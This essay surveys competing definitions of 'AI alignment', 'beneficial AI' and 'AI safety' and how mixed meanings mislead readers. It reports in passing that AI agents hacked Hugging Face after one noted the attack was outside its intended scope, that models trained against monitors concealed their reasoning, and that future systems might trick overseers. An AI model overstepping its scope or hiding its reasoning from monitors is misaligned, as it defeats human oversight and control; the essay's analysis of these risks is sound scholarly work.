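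The imprecision matters when deciding whether a particular AI is aligned. One commenter imagined an AI with a hand-coded method for inferring what its user wants, which generally works well but fails to infer that the user objects to mindcrime. By Christiano's reasoning, this seems to be an aligned AI that has made a mistake. The commenter thought that some kinds or degrees of error must be bad enough that nobody would still describe the AI as trying to do what the user wants, but couldn't say which. Christiano replied that almost certainly nobody will build an AI that never makes a morally relevant mistake, so everyone who talks about aligned or safe AI must mean something milder. That standard would involve reasonable trade-offs, such as how much effort an AI should put into learning people's preferences before acting. He said that nobody had offered a convincing version, and that there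 might be no sharp line between success and failure.

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) criticizes alignment more generally, arguing that it is not well defined, that nobody can generally guarantee it even where it is defined, and that an aligned system could still seriously harm society.

Großmann bases the first claim on the fact that nobody can observe an intention directly. What a user intended could be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, a consequence they expected or an outcome they would have endorsed. After something goes wrong, people can easily pick whichever of these makes the result "unintended". He warns that "misalignment" then becomes an untestable explanation for any failure. He imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People at the time might reasonably have called it aligned.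 If transformers later caused severe harm, anyone judging by consequences could call the same system misaligned, although nothing about it had changed.

Großmann's remedy comes from the law of negligence, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time. He wants people to set the target in advance and then test the system against it. He thinks even this is difficult, because people's values conflict, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want, and using an AI may change the values they later judge it by.

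The transformer example is a bigger problem for the broad definition than for the narrow one, because Arbital's definition refers to good outcomes but doesn't specify when to assess them. Christiano's definition already separates motives from results, as Großmann recommends. But judging by motives lets someone excuse any harm as an honest mistake, just as judging by outcomes lets them call any harm misalignment. Christiano's idealised sense of "wants" makes harm even easier to excuse, because there is no record of what the operator would have wanted on reflection.

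Sometimes an AI records what it took its instructions to mean, so nobody has to reconstruct this afterwards. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", but that the agents should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Investigators may not be able to rely on such notes, however. Großmann also cites research in which training models against monitors that read their reasoning encouraged the models to conceal it.

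For his second claim, which is about proof, Großmann cites Agarwal's work on deciding whether a system satisfies an alignment property for every possible input. For a simple kind of neural network, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. For systems as flexible as a general-purpose computer, no method can always give the answer. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. The results also don't show that alignment is vague. Agarwal could only prove them about an exactly defined property, and the difficulty is in checking whether a system satisfies it.

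For the third claim, Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow a written set of principles from the AI company Anthropic. Teams of these models achieved business goals more effectively than single models, but their solutions followed the principles less well. He admits that none of the studies he cites showed that the individual models were perfectly aligned to begin with. If he is right that good behaviour in each model doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the group, people will need a way to talk about outcomes even if they define the narrow term exactly.

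In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost, instead of whether it is aligned. Christiano's definition specifies the operator but not the degree or the cost. If a developer reports that an assistant stayed within its written permissions in 990 of 1,000 specified tasks, other people can check that claim, and the developer doesn't need the word "aligned" to make it.

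### Defining benefit

London and Heidari have given "beneficial" a mathematical definition. They build on the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who judge how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. Grietzer also recommended this approach as a guide to designing the institutions that govern AI.

In their model, a person has resources $x$, personal characteristics $c$ and a society with conditions $s$. By choosing a way $f$ of using her resources, she achieves a set of activities and states of being

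$$b = f(x; s, c).$$

An older woman who reads library books, for instance, needs to be able to read, to have some way of getting to the library, and to live in a society that has libraries. Her freedom, $Q$, is the set of every $b$ that she could choose. An AI system may change this to a new set, $Q'$. The change is a weak benefit if

$$\forall b \in Q\ \exists b' \in Q'\,[u(b') \succeq u(b)]\ \wedge\ \exists b \in Q\ \exists b' \in Q'\,[u(b') \succ u(b)],$$

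where $u$ stands for her everyday preferences, $\succeq$ means "at least as good as" and $\succ$ means "better than". The first half says that she loses no option without getting one at least as good. The second half is supposed to say that she gains something.

London and Heidari admit that almost any AI system will provide a weak benefit to someone, such as a smart speaker that saves its owner from reaching for a phone to play music. They therefore reserve "meaningful benefit" for two kinds of improvement. The first is to the options that keep a person above a minimum level of basic capabilities, such as health and contact with other people. The second is to the best options she has, judged by her own considered values, as when an AI helps someone in the early stages of cognitive decline keep planning and cooking meals.

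Taken literally, the formula for weak benefit is even easier to satisfy than they say. Suppose a woman can read or watch television and prefers reading. An AI that changes nothing leaves her both options. She has lost nothing, so the first half is true. Reading afterwards is better than watching television before, so the second half is true as well, and an AI that did nothing has benefited her. The formula for basic capabilities has the same structure and can fail in the other direction. If none of a person's options kept her above the minimum, there is no old option for a new one to beat, so giving her the first one doesn't count. London and Heidari say that gains of this sort are the most significant of all. Both faults disappear if the second half requires a new option that no old option matches:

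$$\exists b' \in Q'\ \forall b \in Q\ \neg[u(b) \succeq u(b')].$$

The same repair to the formula for basic capabilities would use that formula's own sets and ranking. Mistakes like these are a point in favour of the method because a reader can find and fix them, which nobody can do with "good outcomes".

The model covers much less than "beneficial AI" does. It describes one person while she interacts with an AI, and it has no way to weigh her gain against someone else's loss. London and Heidari leave largely open whose interests count, though they would give priority to people whom society has historically neglected. They also refuse to put everything a person values on a single scale, so some pairs of options have no ranking. And they treat her values as fixed, which leaves out value corruption, the problem Dai most wanted a broad term to include. Someone could use the model to argue that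 a meal-planning system benefits a particular person. To show that advanced AI has good consequences, they would also need to weigh gains and losses across people and judge changes in what people value.

Some later work specifies a procedure instead of defining the good. Großmann discusses a 2025 proposal by Gabriel and Keeling to align AI with principles that people reach through a fair process. He finds this more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but objects that people must then define a fair process.

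## How mixed meanings mislead readers

In 2018, Dai gave Paul Christiano an example of how the two senses of "alignment" could mislead someone. A writer says, "I'm cautiously optimistic about Paul's work." The reader remembers that Christiano works on "value alignment" and that MIRI calls an AI aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", and concludes that Christiano is making progress on getting AI to do good. The writer meant only that Christiano is making progress on getting AI to try to help its operator, so the reader ends up thinking the whole problem is easier than the writer does.

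Some invented numbers show how large this mistake could be. Suppose the writer thinks researchers have a 70% chance of solving the narrow problem, and that everything else has a 40% chance of going well if they do. Leaving aside any way of succeeding without solving the narrow problem, the writer puts the chance of a good outcome at

$$0.7 \times 0.4 = 28\%$$

The reader concludes that the first researcher puts the chance of a good outcome at 70%. Dai also worried that readers would think alignment researchers disagree more than they do about how hard the broad problem is. If another researcher puts the chance of a good outcome at 30%, the reader will think the two differ by 40 percentage points when they almost agree.

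Nobody in Dai's example says anything false. The reader is misled by combining statements from three people, so none of them could catch the mistake by checking their own. Christiano replied that he would usually need a more precise phrase than "AI alignment" however people defined it, and that he normally spoke of "an AI which is at least trying to help us get what we want". Dai thought that was good too.

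Dai made this reader up, but in the same thread he had himself misread Christiano's phrase "what H wants". He said he might once have understood that Christiano meant an idealised kind of wanting, then forgotten it and not reread the post. He also blamed Christiano's remarks about values changing over time. Dai thought it made no sense to want your true values to change, so he assumed Christiano meant people's current views. Christiano also thinks he misunderstood Bensinger when he adopted the word "alignment".

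These are real misreadings by people who care a great deal about definitions and could question the person who wrote them. Stating a definition once therefore isn't enough, even for an expert. But these cases don't show how often other readers go wrong, or whether those readers end up as hopeful as the one in Dai's example.

A recent blog post, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), contains the kind of sentence Dai was worried about. It presents as good news that "as models become more capable, they are also more aligned", based partly on spec compliance, which is how well a model follows its developer's written rules for its behaviour. In the next sentence, the post warns that the improvement isn't enough to match the higher stakes that come with more capable models. A reader who sees only the good news, perhaps in a quotation, could easily think the danger is shrinking.

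### How "alignment" entered product training

In 2023, Krueger wanted people to keep "alignment" for intent alignment. He discussed the word again in two undated blog posts, *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* and *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*. The first seems to be from 2026, because he uses his 2021 PhD thesis as an example of how people talked five years ago.

Krueger begins with a researcher who recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". He thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. Krueger's 2021 PhD thesis described "AI alignment" as the more specific name for work on existential risk, while "AI safety" also covered problems like preventing self-driving car crashes. A reader who learned the terms in 2021 would therefore misunderstand this researcher's job almost completely.

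Krueger traces the change to GPT-3, the language model that came before ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it didn't follow instructions. It could still do many tasks if you set them up cleverly. For example, if you gave it a list of fruits in English and French and left the last French word blank, it would probably fill in "Pomme" for "Apple". The model could already produce the French, so engineers needed to get it to act as if it wanted to do what people asked, and the techniques for this came from alignment research. In Krueger's account, problems that most AI researchers had dismissed as nonsense very quickly became central to their field.

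Researchers then began to use "alignment" for getting language models to do what we want. Krueger points out that this is different from getting them to *want* to do what we want, because a model may want to do it and still fail because it doesn't know how.

The paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, shows this wider use. In a passage quoted by Jha and colleagues, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) say that language models can be untruthful, toxic or simply unhelpful, and add, "In other words, these models are not aligned with their users." A model may be untruthful because it doesn't know the facts, which Christiano's definition would not count as misalignment. Yet Christiano is one of the paper's 20 authors. His co-authors may have chosen the wording, but his name on the paper suggests how hard it is for one person to preserve a word's definition once an industry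 finds the word useful.

### Krueger's five confusions

Krueger lists five mistakes he thinks the word "alignment" now encourages. One is to confuse alignment with assurance. When a company says its model is aligned, he writes, it means that the model seems aligned to the company's staff. They can't simply read its goals in the program, because they trained it by trial and error, much as you train a dog with treats. He says this confusion "can, and does" lead to false assurance, but he doesn't give an example of someone who relied on such a claim and was wrong.

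People also say an AI is "aligned" when they should say how aligned it is. No AI has ever been perfectly aligned, and Krueger thinks nobody knows how close to perfect an AI's alignment needs to be.

Another mistake is to treat a tool's good behavior as evidence that an agent acting on its own would also behave well. We expect a translation app to translate when we ask, and we don't need it to share our values. But if we give an AI full control and its values differ somewhat from ours, we may not be able to take that control back. Krueger thinks most of today's AI agents still work like tools that follow an instruction and wait for the next one. He expects this to change, because an AI that guesses what you would want next and does it is more powerful.

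Krueger himself uses "alignment" inconsistently. He first says that alignment is only about what an AI wants, but later explains "intent alignment" as the AI behaving as intended. An AI that wants to help but doesn't know how is aligned in the first sense and may not be in the second. He is partly reporting how other people talk, but the inconsistency shows how easily the meaning can change, even in a post that warns about it.

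The remaining two confusions are about the future. Readers who hear that alignment is going well may assume that current methods will also work on superintelligent systems. Krueger doubts this, because such systems may be able to trick their overseers. Companies also plan to have AIs build smarter AIs, and those AIs may work completely differently from the models that researchers know how to train.

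Finally, people equate solving alignment with avoiding catastrophe. Even if researchers solved the technical problem, someone would still have to decide whose intentions or values the AI should serve, and Krueger thinks competition may decide it. AIs might end up aligned with companies that care about profit, or with a small group planning a coup. In an earlier talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) argued along similar lines that safety is expensive, for instance when it means keeping a person involved in every decision, and that developers don't have enough reason to pay for it because it is a common good.

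A comment under *Safety isn't safety without a social model* goes further, claiming that you can't adequately check whether any purely technical research, including alignment research, will help or harm human flourishing without a model of how people, businesses and governments will use the results. If so, a technical success may not count as progress towards a good outcome until someone has worked out who will use it and for what. The commenter was replying to someone who mostly agreed but thought that research on aligning AI specifically with human flourishing could be more helpful than most.

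### Misreadings that make things look worse

Krueger concludes that all five confusions make the situation seem better than it is. He is right about his own list, partly because the sentences he considers, such as "Our AI is very aligned" and "alignment is going well", are good news. A reader who mistakes one piece of good news for a bigger one will be too hopeful. The reader in Dai's example makes the same kind of mistake.

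Mixed meanings can also make readers misunderstand bad news. Suppose a writer says nobody knows how to align AI, and means that nobody knows how to make superintelligence turn out well for the world. A reader who takes "align" in the product sense will think companies can't get a chatbot to follow instructions. The InstructGPT sentence could also cause needless alarm. Someone who learned about alignment from books on AI takeover may read that GPT-3 was "not aligned" and imagine a machine with hostile plans, when the problem was partly that its answers weren't helpful.

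People make a similar mistake with the word "safety". According to *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, they often take "AI safety" to mean that nobody should ever take any risks. A reader who believes this will think that safety researchers are asking for something impossible. Others think that building a safe but useless AI would count as success, which makes the job sound much too easy.

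Krueger could still be right about the overall effect, since companies have an obvious reason to publish good news about their own products. But researchers and campaigners also publish warnings, and he doesn't compare how often people misread the warnings and the good news.

### Disagreements that the word hides

Krueger writes mainly about people who worry that AI will cause human extinction. Jha and colleagues also consider researchers who don't share that worry, and argue that the word "alignment" hides real disagreements between the groups. They use a conceptual method, looking for cases where work that serves one of their three ideals of alignment sets back another.

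Researchers disagree partly about what they are trying to align. Those who want AI to do its tasks reliably mean a model's behaviour, which they can measure. Those who worry about social harm mean a whole system in use, including the people and institutions around it. Those who worry about takeover mean whatever a future superintelligent AI would be optimising for.

A system that recommends videos can meet one of these aims and fail another. If its developers want people to click as often as possible, and people do, the system is aligned in the sense of task reliability. If it also makes its users addicted or more polarised, critics can call the same system misaligned. The two sides disagree about what the system ought to do, not about any measurement. Because both use a technical-sounding word, the dispute can look like one about engineering.

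Jha and colleagues don't think every such disagreement is about values. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give low priority to preventing one must think it unlikely, and that is a disagreement about facts. The word "alignment" can therefore obscure whether people disagree about values or facts, and they can't settle the dispute until they know which.

Even people with the same politics can misunderstand each other. Researchers have found that facial recognition programs make more mistakes on darker-skinned faces because the training data contained too few of them. Better data would reduce those errors. But IBM, which made one of the programs, had also tested facial recognition software with the New York police. If you worry about how the police will use the software, better accuracy won't help and could make things worse. Jha and colleagues want researchers to say whether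 they are worried about bad data or about misuse, because the remedies differ.

Several of their recommendations address how researchers and officials should handle these differences. They ask authors to say what they are aligning and with what, and they recommend that large conferences divide alignment into subareas, each with its own reviewers. In support, they cite a 2025 analysis by Roytburg and Miller, who found that AI ethics researchers and AI safety researchers mostly cite work from their own side.

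Separate reviewers would probably understand a paper's methods better, but using them might also make it easier for each side to ignore the other, which would work against the aim of bringing these conflicts into the open. For example, a paper on reducing false statements might go only to reviewers who care about misinformation, who wouldn't ask whether the method also makes a model better at deceiving its overseers. Roytburg and Miller suggested ways to unify the two literatures. Jha and colleagues call this premature, because citation counts can't show whether the two sets of aims conflict. They are also cautious about their own suggestion, because there are more than three ideas of alignment and they don't want conferences to treat theirs as fixed.

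Jha and colleagues' advice on policy is easier to accept. In the EU's AI Act, legislators mention "alignment with human intent" and the need to evaluate models with appropriate tools, but they don't distinguish between kinds of alignment when they discuss audits. An auditor who checks for demographic bias needs very different methods from one who checks whether a model can copy itself onto other computers. An official could order one audit while worrying about the other problem. Jha and colleagues don't report that this has happened, but the mistake is plausible, and officials could easily avoid it by naming the harm they want auditors to look for.

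### Speakers who benefit from both meanings

The confusion described so far could be accidental, but LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, use ideas from the philosophy of language to argue that speakers can also gain from it. Polysemy means that one word has several related meanings. It is usually harmless, but they call it strategic when a speaker benefits from two meanings at once and can deny one of them if challenged. They compare it to insinuation. For example, George W. Bush cited the Dred Scott case, in which the Supreme Court upheld slavery, as a bad decision. They say he was hinting that he would be willing to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling.

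They invent the word "glosslighting" for doing this with technical terms. A speaker uses a familiar word that makes people think of something impressive, then falls back on a narrow definition when someone objects. Their best example is a well-known paper by Wei and colleagues on "chain of thought", a method in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer. Wei and colleagues state in the title that the method "elicits reasoning" in large language models, but in the text they leave open whether the model is actually reasoning. They can therefore point critics to the careful wording in the text, even though people who read only the title will have seen the stronger claim.

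According to LaCroix and colleagues, "alignment" misleads readers in the same way. The public takes it to mean that an AI is in harmony with human values, while researchers usually mean something narrower, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers. A developer can therefore seem to promise ethical behaviour while committing only to a particular training method or test score.

LaCroix and colleagues count a use as strategic, whether or not the speaker intends to mislead, if people can foresee that it will mislead and if companies, journalists or funders reward it. Leaving out intent makes sense, because a well-meaning engineer can repeat a misleading phrase that someone else chose for its effect. But this definition also makes the charge very easy to bring, since almost any ordinary word that becomes a technical term will mislead somebody. The important questions are how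 many people the word misleads and how badly.

Their evidence on this point is thin for "alignment". They quote newspaper headlines about AI "hallucinations", but none about alignment, and they don't quote a developer who claimed the broad meaning and then retreated to the narrow one. They do cite research by Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), who found that people who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it. That gives companies a reason to keep their language mysterious, but it doesn't show what anyone thinks "alignment" means. Jha and colleagues also have no survey of readers. They make the fair point that researchers have to sort out the concepts before they can study them, but that leaves open how many people the word confuses. Gil's Twitter poll didn't ask about this either.

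LaCroix and colleagues also give researchers a table of plainer language to use with journalists and policymakers. For "alignment", they suggest describing how closely a model's outputs match what its developers or users prefer, or just speaking of a bug or a design defect. Describing outputs this way would help a journalist writing about a rude chatbot but badly mislead one writing about deception, because an AI that was hiding its real aims would produce exactly the outputs its developers liked. The description reflects only one of the disputed meanings of "alignment". The table also explains "friendliness" as "alignment constraints or guardrails", which uses a word that researchers were supposed to avoid.

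This choice reflects a disagreement about takeover. Jha and colleagues treat avoiding a takeover as a serious aim that some researchers have and others don't. LaCroix and colleagues think that loaded words encourage speculation about superintelligence, and that the same words therefore produce both hype and panic. Their argument supports the point that not all misreadings make AI look safer, but we can't judge from it whether a takeover is likely, because people could be using misleading words about a real danger.

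### Whether "beneficial" has the same problem

"Beneficial AI" can also have two meanings at once. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter wanted AI to benefit society, but they also wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An advertising program that gets people to gamble more does what its owner wants. The owner could cite that sentence to call the program beneficial, while the public took the word to mean good for them.

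There is no sign that the signatories wanted to give anyone this excuse. They also called for research in economics, law and philosophy, which they would have had little need for if obedience were enough. By the standard of LaCroix and colleagues, though, the signatories' good intentions don't settle the matter. A company could use an even weaker meaning, London and Heidari's definition of weak benefit, which almost any AI system meets for somebody.

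This would be harder to get away with using the word "beneficial" than the word "alignment", because most people already know what "beneficial" means. If the gambling company said it only meant that the program followed orders, they would see that it was weakening its original claim. When a company says that by "aligned" it only meant that its model scored well on a test of following instructions, many people won't know whether it has weakened its claim.

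## Other ways to name the whole and the part

The 2018 proposal has names for two subjects, but the people arguing over it were interested in at least three. MIRI was interested in the full technical problem of building powerful AI that is safe and that people can direct. That problem is broader than intent alignment but narrower than beneficial AI, so the proposal has no name for it.

*The problem with the word alignment*, an essay from the AI Objectives Institute, lists six problems that people call "alignment". One is understanding how a neural network works inside, so that people can predict what it will do. Under the 2018 proposal, a researcher who studies this can't say she works on alignment, because she isn't shaping an AI's motives. She can say she works on beneficial AI, but that term is broad enough to include a tax economist's work.

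Bensinger gives a more extreme example, in which researchers know that an AI wants to kill them. They limit its abilities so that it still wants to but is too dumb to find a way, and has to work with them to get any of what it wants. Bensinger considers this a pretty central example of alignment research, though he isn't optimistic about the approach. The commenter he was talking to wondered whether people who work on an AI's motives would now need a name like "actually real-alignment-targeting-directly alignment research".

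Bensinger had marked out this middle subject more carefully in October 2022, in replies to Nate Soares's post *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. Bensinger imagined a project that uses an early AGI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. The project has to choose the right tasks for the AI, make it capable of them, and direct its thinking at them reliably without catastrophic side effects. Bensinger called only the last of these "alignment".

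He wanted a name that kept attention on design, but people may still read a technical description politically. Someone who had just talked to Yudkowsky described one version of MIRI's aim as getting AIs to do a few very difficult tasks safely, to end the period of greatest danger. A reader replied that this was another way to describe "a superintelligent weapon system".

### Adding a word to "alignment"

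Bensinger has basically given up on getting everyone to use "AI alignment" in one way. He thinks people can at best say whether they mean outcome alignment or intent alignment when the difference matters. Outcome alignment is the broad term and intent alignment the narrow one. The broad term also covers whatever else an AI needs for its good intentions to produce good results, such as knowledge and skill, along with any limits that people place on it.

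This pair is easy to adopt because writers can keep using "alignment" and need only add a word to existing sentences. But they will leave it out whenever they think the context is clear, and their readers will then have the same problem as before.

Outcome alignment comes close to naming MIRI's subject, because Yudkowsky's definition is about developing machines, which excludes the economist. But the word "good" makes the definition cover other questions too. On Arbital, Yudkowsky also summarised the problem as creating AI systems "such that running them is a good idea", and running a perfectly designed AI could be a bad idea if a dictator were about to seize it.

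A commenter on Krueger's 2023 post mentioned another qualifier, "behavioural alignment", which a team led by Geoffrey Irving had used for getting AI systems to do what people want. Another commenter thought that work needed no name beyond "AI engineering", and said machine-learning researchers find it ridiculous when people who worry about extinction act as if nobody else wants systems to work as intended.

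Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, name two kinds of alignment according to whose goals an AI serves. An AI has direct alignment if its goals are consistent with its operator's, even if it harms other people. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

In their example of a failure of direct alignment, Ted wants software that screens job applicants without racial bias, so he removes race from its training data. The software learns to use names, addresses and schools instead, so its decisions are still biased and Ted doesn't get what he wanted. In their example of a failure of social alignment, Mark builds a system to keep people on a social network for as long as possible. It works, but it also makes them much more polarised, and Mark carries on when he finds out.

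Direct alignment is wider than intent alignment. Korinek and Balwit include three steps in it: working out what the operator wants, conveying that to the AI, and getting the AI to turn it into the right actions. Ted's software went wrong somewhere in these steps, but few people would say it had bad motives.

Social alignment needs some account of what society wants. Korinek and Balwit's ideal is the social welfare function, a formula from economics that ranks outcomes by combining how well off each person is. They think this ideal is unattainable in practice, and that people would have to settle for a partial ranking, in which they agree that some outcomes are better than others and leave the rest unranked. Defined this way, "social alignment" is more specific than "good outcomes", although someone still has to choose the formula.

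An AI can have either kind of alignment without the other, so the two terms don't name a whole and its part, although they sound as if they do. If Mark told his system to polarise people and it refused, it would be socially aligned but directly misaligned. The terms are most useful for describing this conflict between an operator and everyone else, which Korinek and Balwit want governments and other institutions to manage. They are less useful to someone who studies how networks work inside.

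Korinek and Balwit do mention a name that would suit her, "AI control problem", which they say people often use for the broader challenge of making sure an AI's actions are desirable. On this usage, value alignment is one part of the challenge and limiting the AI's capability is another. But Yudkowsky disliked the adversarial sound of "control", and many researchers now use "AI control" for the narrower problem of keeping an AI from doing harm even if it has harmful goals.

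### Goalcraft and aimability

The essay that proposed "aimability" for the technical problem paired it with "goalcraft", the study of which goals for AI would lead to the best outcomes. Together the two terms cover much of what people mean by "alignment", but neither names the whole. The essay suggested that people stop using "alignment" but offered no replacement for it.

Aimability fits MIRI's subject well. An AI is aimable if it will do what its developer or user intends, however its engineers achieve this. Bensinger's hostile but dim-witted AI could qualify. But the pair has no term for an AI's motives, the topic for which intent alignment is most useful.

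The author's main reason for wanting a second term resembles Dai's worry about priorities. The author argues that without a word for choosing an AI's goals, people will drift towards working on aimability, where a researcher can quickly improve a score and publish a paper. The author compared the present situation to putting car engine designers and navigation programmers into one field called "Gud Car Studies", even though engineers can build a good engine without knowing where the driver wants to go.

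One commenter thought people already had terms for this, since "outer alignment" means giving an AI the right objective and "inner alignment" means getting it to pursue that objective. But one common definition of outer alignment starts from what the designers want. A reader of the moral-achievement essay pointed out that this leaves a third problem with no settled name, which is closing the gap between the goals people have and the goals they ought to have. "Goalcraft" includes that problem.

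Another commenter thought the two aims conflict. To make an AI predictable, you would tell it as little as possible beyond what it needs to paint a particular car red. To let it recognise when someone is misusing it, you would have to tell it a lot about the world. People can still study the two separately, but this suggests that the choice of goal may affect how the AI is designed.

The words themselves may also be a problem. A third commenter doubted that serious people would use either one and thought "goalcraft" sounded like something from a fantasy novel.

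### Byrnes's three terms

Steven Byrnes, who works on how to make AGI safe if it resembles a human brain, uses three terms. "Safe and beneficial AGI" means the whole project. "AGI safety" is the part concerned with preventing accidents in which AGI kills everyone. "Alignment" is narrower still and means that the AGI is trying to do what its designer intended it to try to do. Containing a hostile AGI would therefore be safety work but not alignment work, and preventing people from deliberately misusing AGI would belong only to the whole project.

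Byrnes calls a disaster an accident if the people who programmed or supervised the AGI didn't intend it. In his terms, "AGI safety" has succeeded even if an obedient AGI kills everyone because a murderer told it to. He admits this sounds odd, but says other fields talk the same way. Work on the safety of nuclear weapons, for example, doesn't try to prevent an authorised launch. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, he also compares the technical problem to designing nuclear power plants that are passively safe, meaning they stay safe without anyone having to act.

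Byrnes's definition of "alignment" leaves open what the designer should intend. Some researchers include an answer in their definition, for example that the AGI should follow its supervisor's wishes, share the supervisor's values, or share humanity's values. Byrnes thinks nobody knows the right answer yet. It might be possible to build an AGI that wants only to design a better solar cell, and he would like to be able to call it aligned even though it shares nobody's values.

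Of these schemes, this one comes closest to naming all three subjects. Its name for the middle subject doesn't fit perfectly, because an AGI that never does anything passes Byrnes's test for safety, whereas MIRI wanted an AGI that people could direct to do ambitious things.

### AI existential safety

Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, wanted a broad name that refers directly to what people fear. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a blog post, quotes at length from a podcast on which he explained why. Around 2015, he said, people who worried about human extinction began using "AI safety" as a euphemism. He wasn't sure this was a mistake, because it was hard to talk about bad outcomes at all then. But by 2020 he had often heard people say that navigation for self-driving cars isn't really AI safety, and he wondered what the phrase could mean if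 preventing car crashes didn't count.

Critch therefore prefers "AI existential safety". Alignment is a narrower subject within it, and he doesn't think alignment is enough. Nobody wants polluted air, but people drive to work anyway, because each driver gets the whole benefit of the trip and only a tiny share of the harm. AIs that each serve their own user perfectly could destroy humanity in the same way. Critch thinks this is a more likely cause of extinction than a failure to align any single system.

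In a 2020 report, Critch and Krueger replaced "alignment" with "delegation" because "delegation" is easier to apply to groups. If one person delegates a task to one AI, they have roughly the usual alignment problem. If many people delegate to many AIs, it isn't clear what "aligned" would mean. It could mean that each AI is aligned with its own user, or that all of them together are aligned with everyone. Some people might also get very poor while others got very rich. Critch thought the debate over what counts as aligned was important, but people don't have to settle it before asking whether AI caused human extinction.

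He also thought that companies would solve the one-person, one-AI problem without much encouragement, because they can't sell a powerful system that won't do what anyone wants. As soon as they did, the technology would spread from the laboratory through the economy, leaving no time to prepare for many such systems interacting. The history of InstructGPT fits the first part of this argument, since alignment techniques did help to turn a language model into a product, but it provides little evidence about whether the interactions would be deadly.

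This name is ambiguous too. Critch uses "existential risk" only for extinction, because people can more easily agree on what that is. Bostrom's definition also includes anything that would permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential, such as a regime of suffering that nobody could escape. Critch would call outcomes like that "societal-scale risks". Bensinger has accepted "AGI existential safety" as the best available name for making the arrival of AGI go well. He means "existential" in Bostrom's wide sense, and worries that people hear "extinction". He also dislikes that "safety" leaves out the good things AI could do.

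*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of AI existential safety, presents alignment as one concept within the field. Under its definition, an AI is aligned if it behaves according to the values of some person, institution or larger group. This leaves the technical side of existential safety without a short name. A commenter on Krueger's 2023 post looked for one but could only suggest, not very seriously, renaming the AI Alignment Forum after "AIdontkilleveryoneism". Someone who appears to be Krueger replied that nobody could yet clearly define which research counts as technical work on existential safety. Researchers should say which kind of technical work they do and keep "existential safety" for the problem that motivates them.

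### "AI safety" as the umbrella

Gil wanted people to replace "AI alignment" with "AI safety", and to use "AI control" for the technical part. In the replies to *Don't call it AI alignment*, one reader, who had written a paper on the subject, put both control and alignment under "AI safety". Control meant keeping the ability to restrain AIs, and alignment meant getting them to produce "all and only the outcomes their creators want". Another reader asked whether an AGI that was certain never to conquer humanity, but killed thousands of people a year, would count as safe, and suggested reserving "X-risk safety" for the danger of conquest or destruction so that nobody could simply call such an AGI safe.

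Soares objects to "AI safety" because it names one part of the problem as if it were the whole. His goal is to use AI to produce outcomes that are nearly as good as possible in the long run, and he thinks humanity must eventually build superintelligence to get them. Avoiding disaster is only a step towards that goal. He says people should drop a label if it makes them confuse the step with the goal.

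He does use the word "safe", but in a sense no outsider would guess. He calls an AGI safe if deploying it carries at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. His reasoning, which may be right, is that anyone who could get the risk that low, with an AGI powerful enough to end the period of greatest danger, would have solved most of the problem and could easily reduce the risk much further.

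Aleksi Maunu, replying to Soares, had trouble thinking of cases where safety and a good future would conflict, apart from permanent surveillance that stopped anyone from developing advanced AI. Another commenter added economic stagnation. Both would prevent a catastrophe but leave humanity much worse off than it could have been, so safety and a good future are different goals. Maunu still thought safety was a good goal for now, because people with very different moral views can agree on it and argue about what a great future looks like once the danger has passed.

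A commenter called ThomasW defended "safety" by arguing that people hear what they want to hear. Everyone already wants good outcomes, so if you tell ordinary AI researchers to produce good long-term outcomes, one will take it as permission to build more powerful AI as fast as possible and another will work on racist errors in image recognition. "Safety" at least starts the conversation with AI systems behaving badly in ways nobody intended, and you can then explain extinction as an extreme example. This applies Christiano's complaint about the Arbital definition to public messages, and it counts against "beneficial AI" just as much.

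Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want to use "AI safety" broadly, but they would include bias and privacy on equal terms. So anyone who likes the name has to say which harms it covers.

### Positive alignment

The 2018 proposal uses "beneficial AI" for the broad problem and limits "AI alignment" to the AI's motives. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) brings benefit back under "alignment". It defines positive alignment as developing AI that actively supports human and ecological flourishing while remaining safe and cooperative, and it calls the existing work on preventing harm "negative alignment". Its 16 authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

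Laukkonen and colleagues take the idea from psychology. For most of the twentieth century, psychologists concentrated on mental illness and learned a great deal about it, but you can't learn what a good life is from a test for depression. Positive psychology later added the study of wellbeing and purpose. Laukkonen and colleagues think AI research is at a similar point, and they want to add to the work on safety without replacing it.

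They also describe the difference with a landscape of possible behaviour. Training pushes an AI away from known failures, such as helping with weapons or flattering its user. Once it is clear of them, nothing pushes it in any particular direction, and it settles in a large region where it is merely "not-unsafe". Positive alignment would give it something to move towards. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest this might prevent some failures that developers now fix one at a time, often after the harm is done. As evidence, they cite studies in which methods from positive psychology reduced psychiatric symptoms. These studies are a reason to try the approach with AI, but not to expect it to work, because people and language models are too different.

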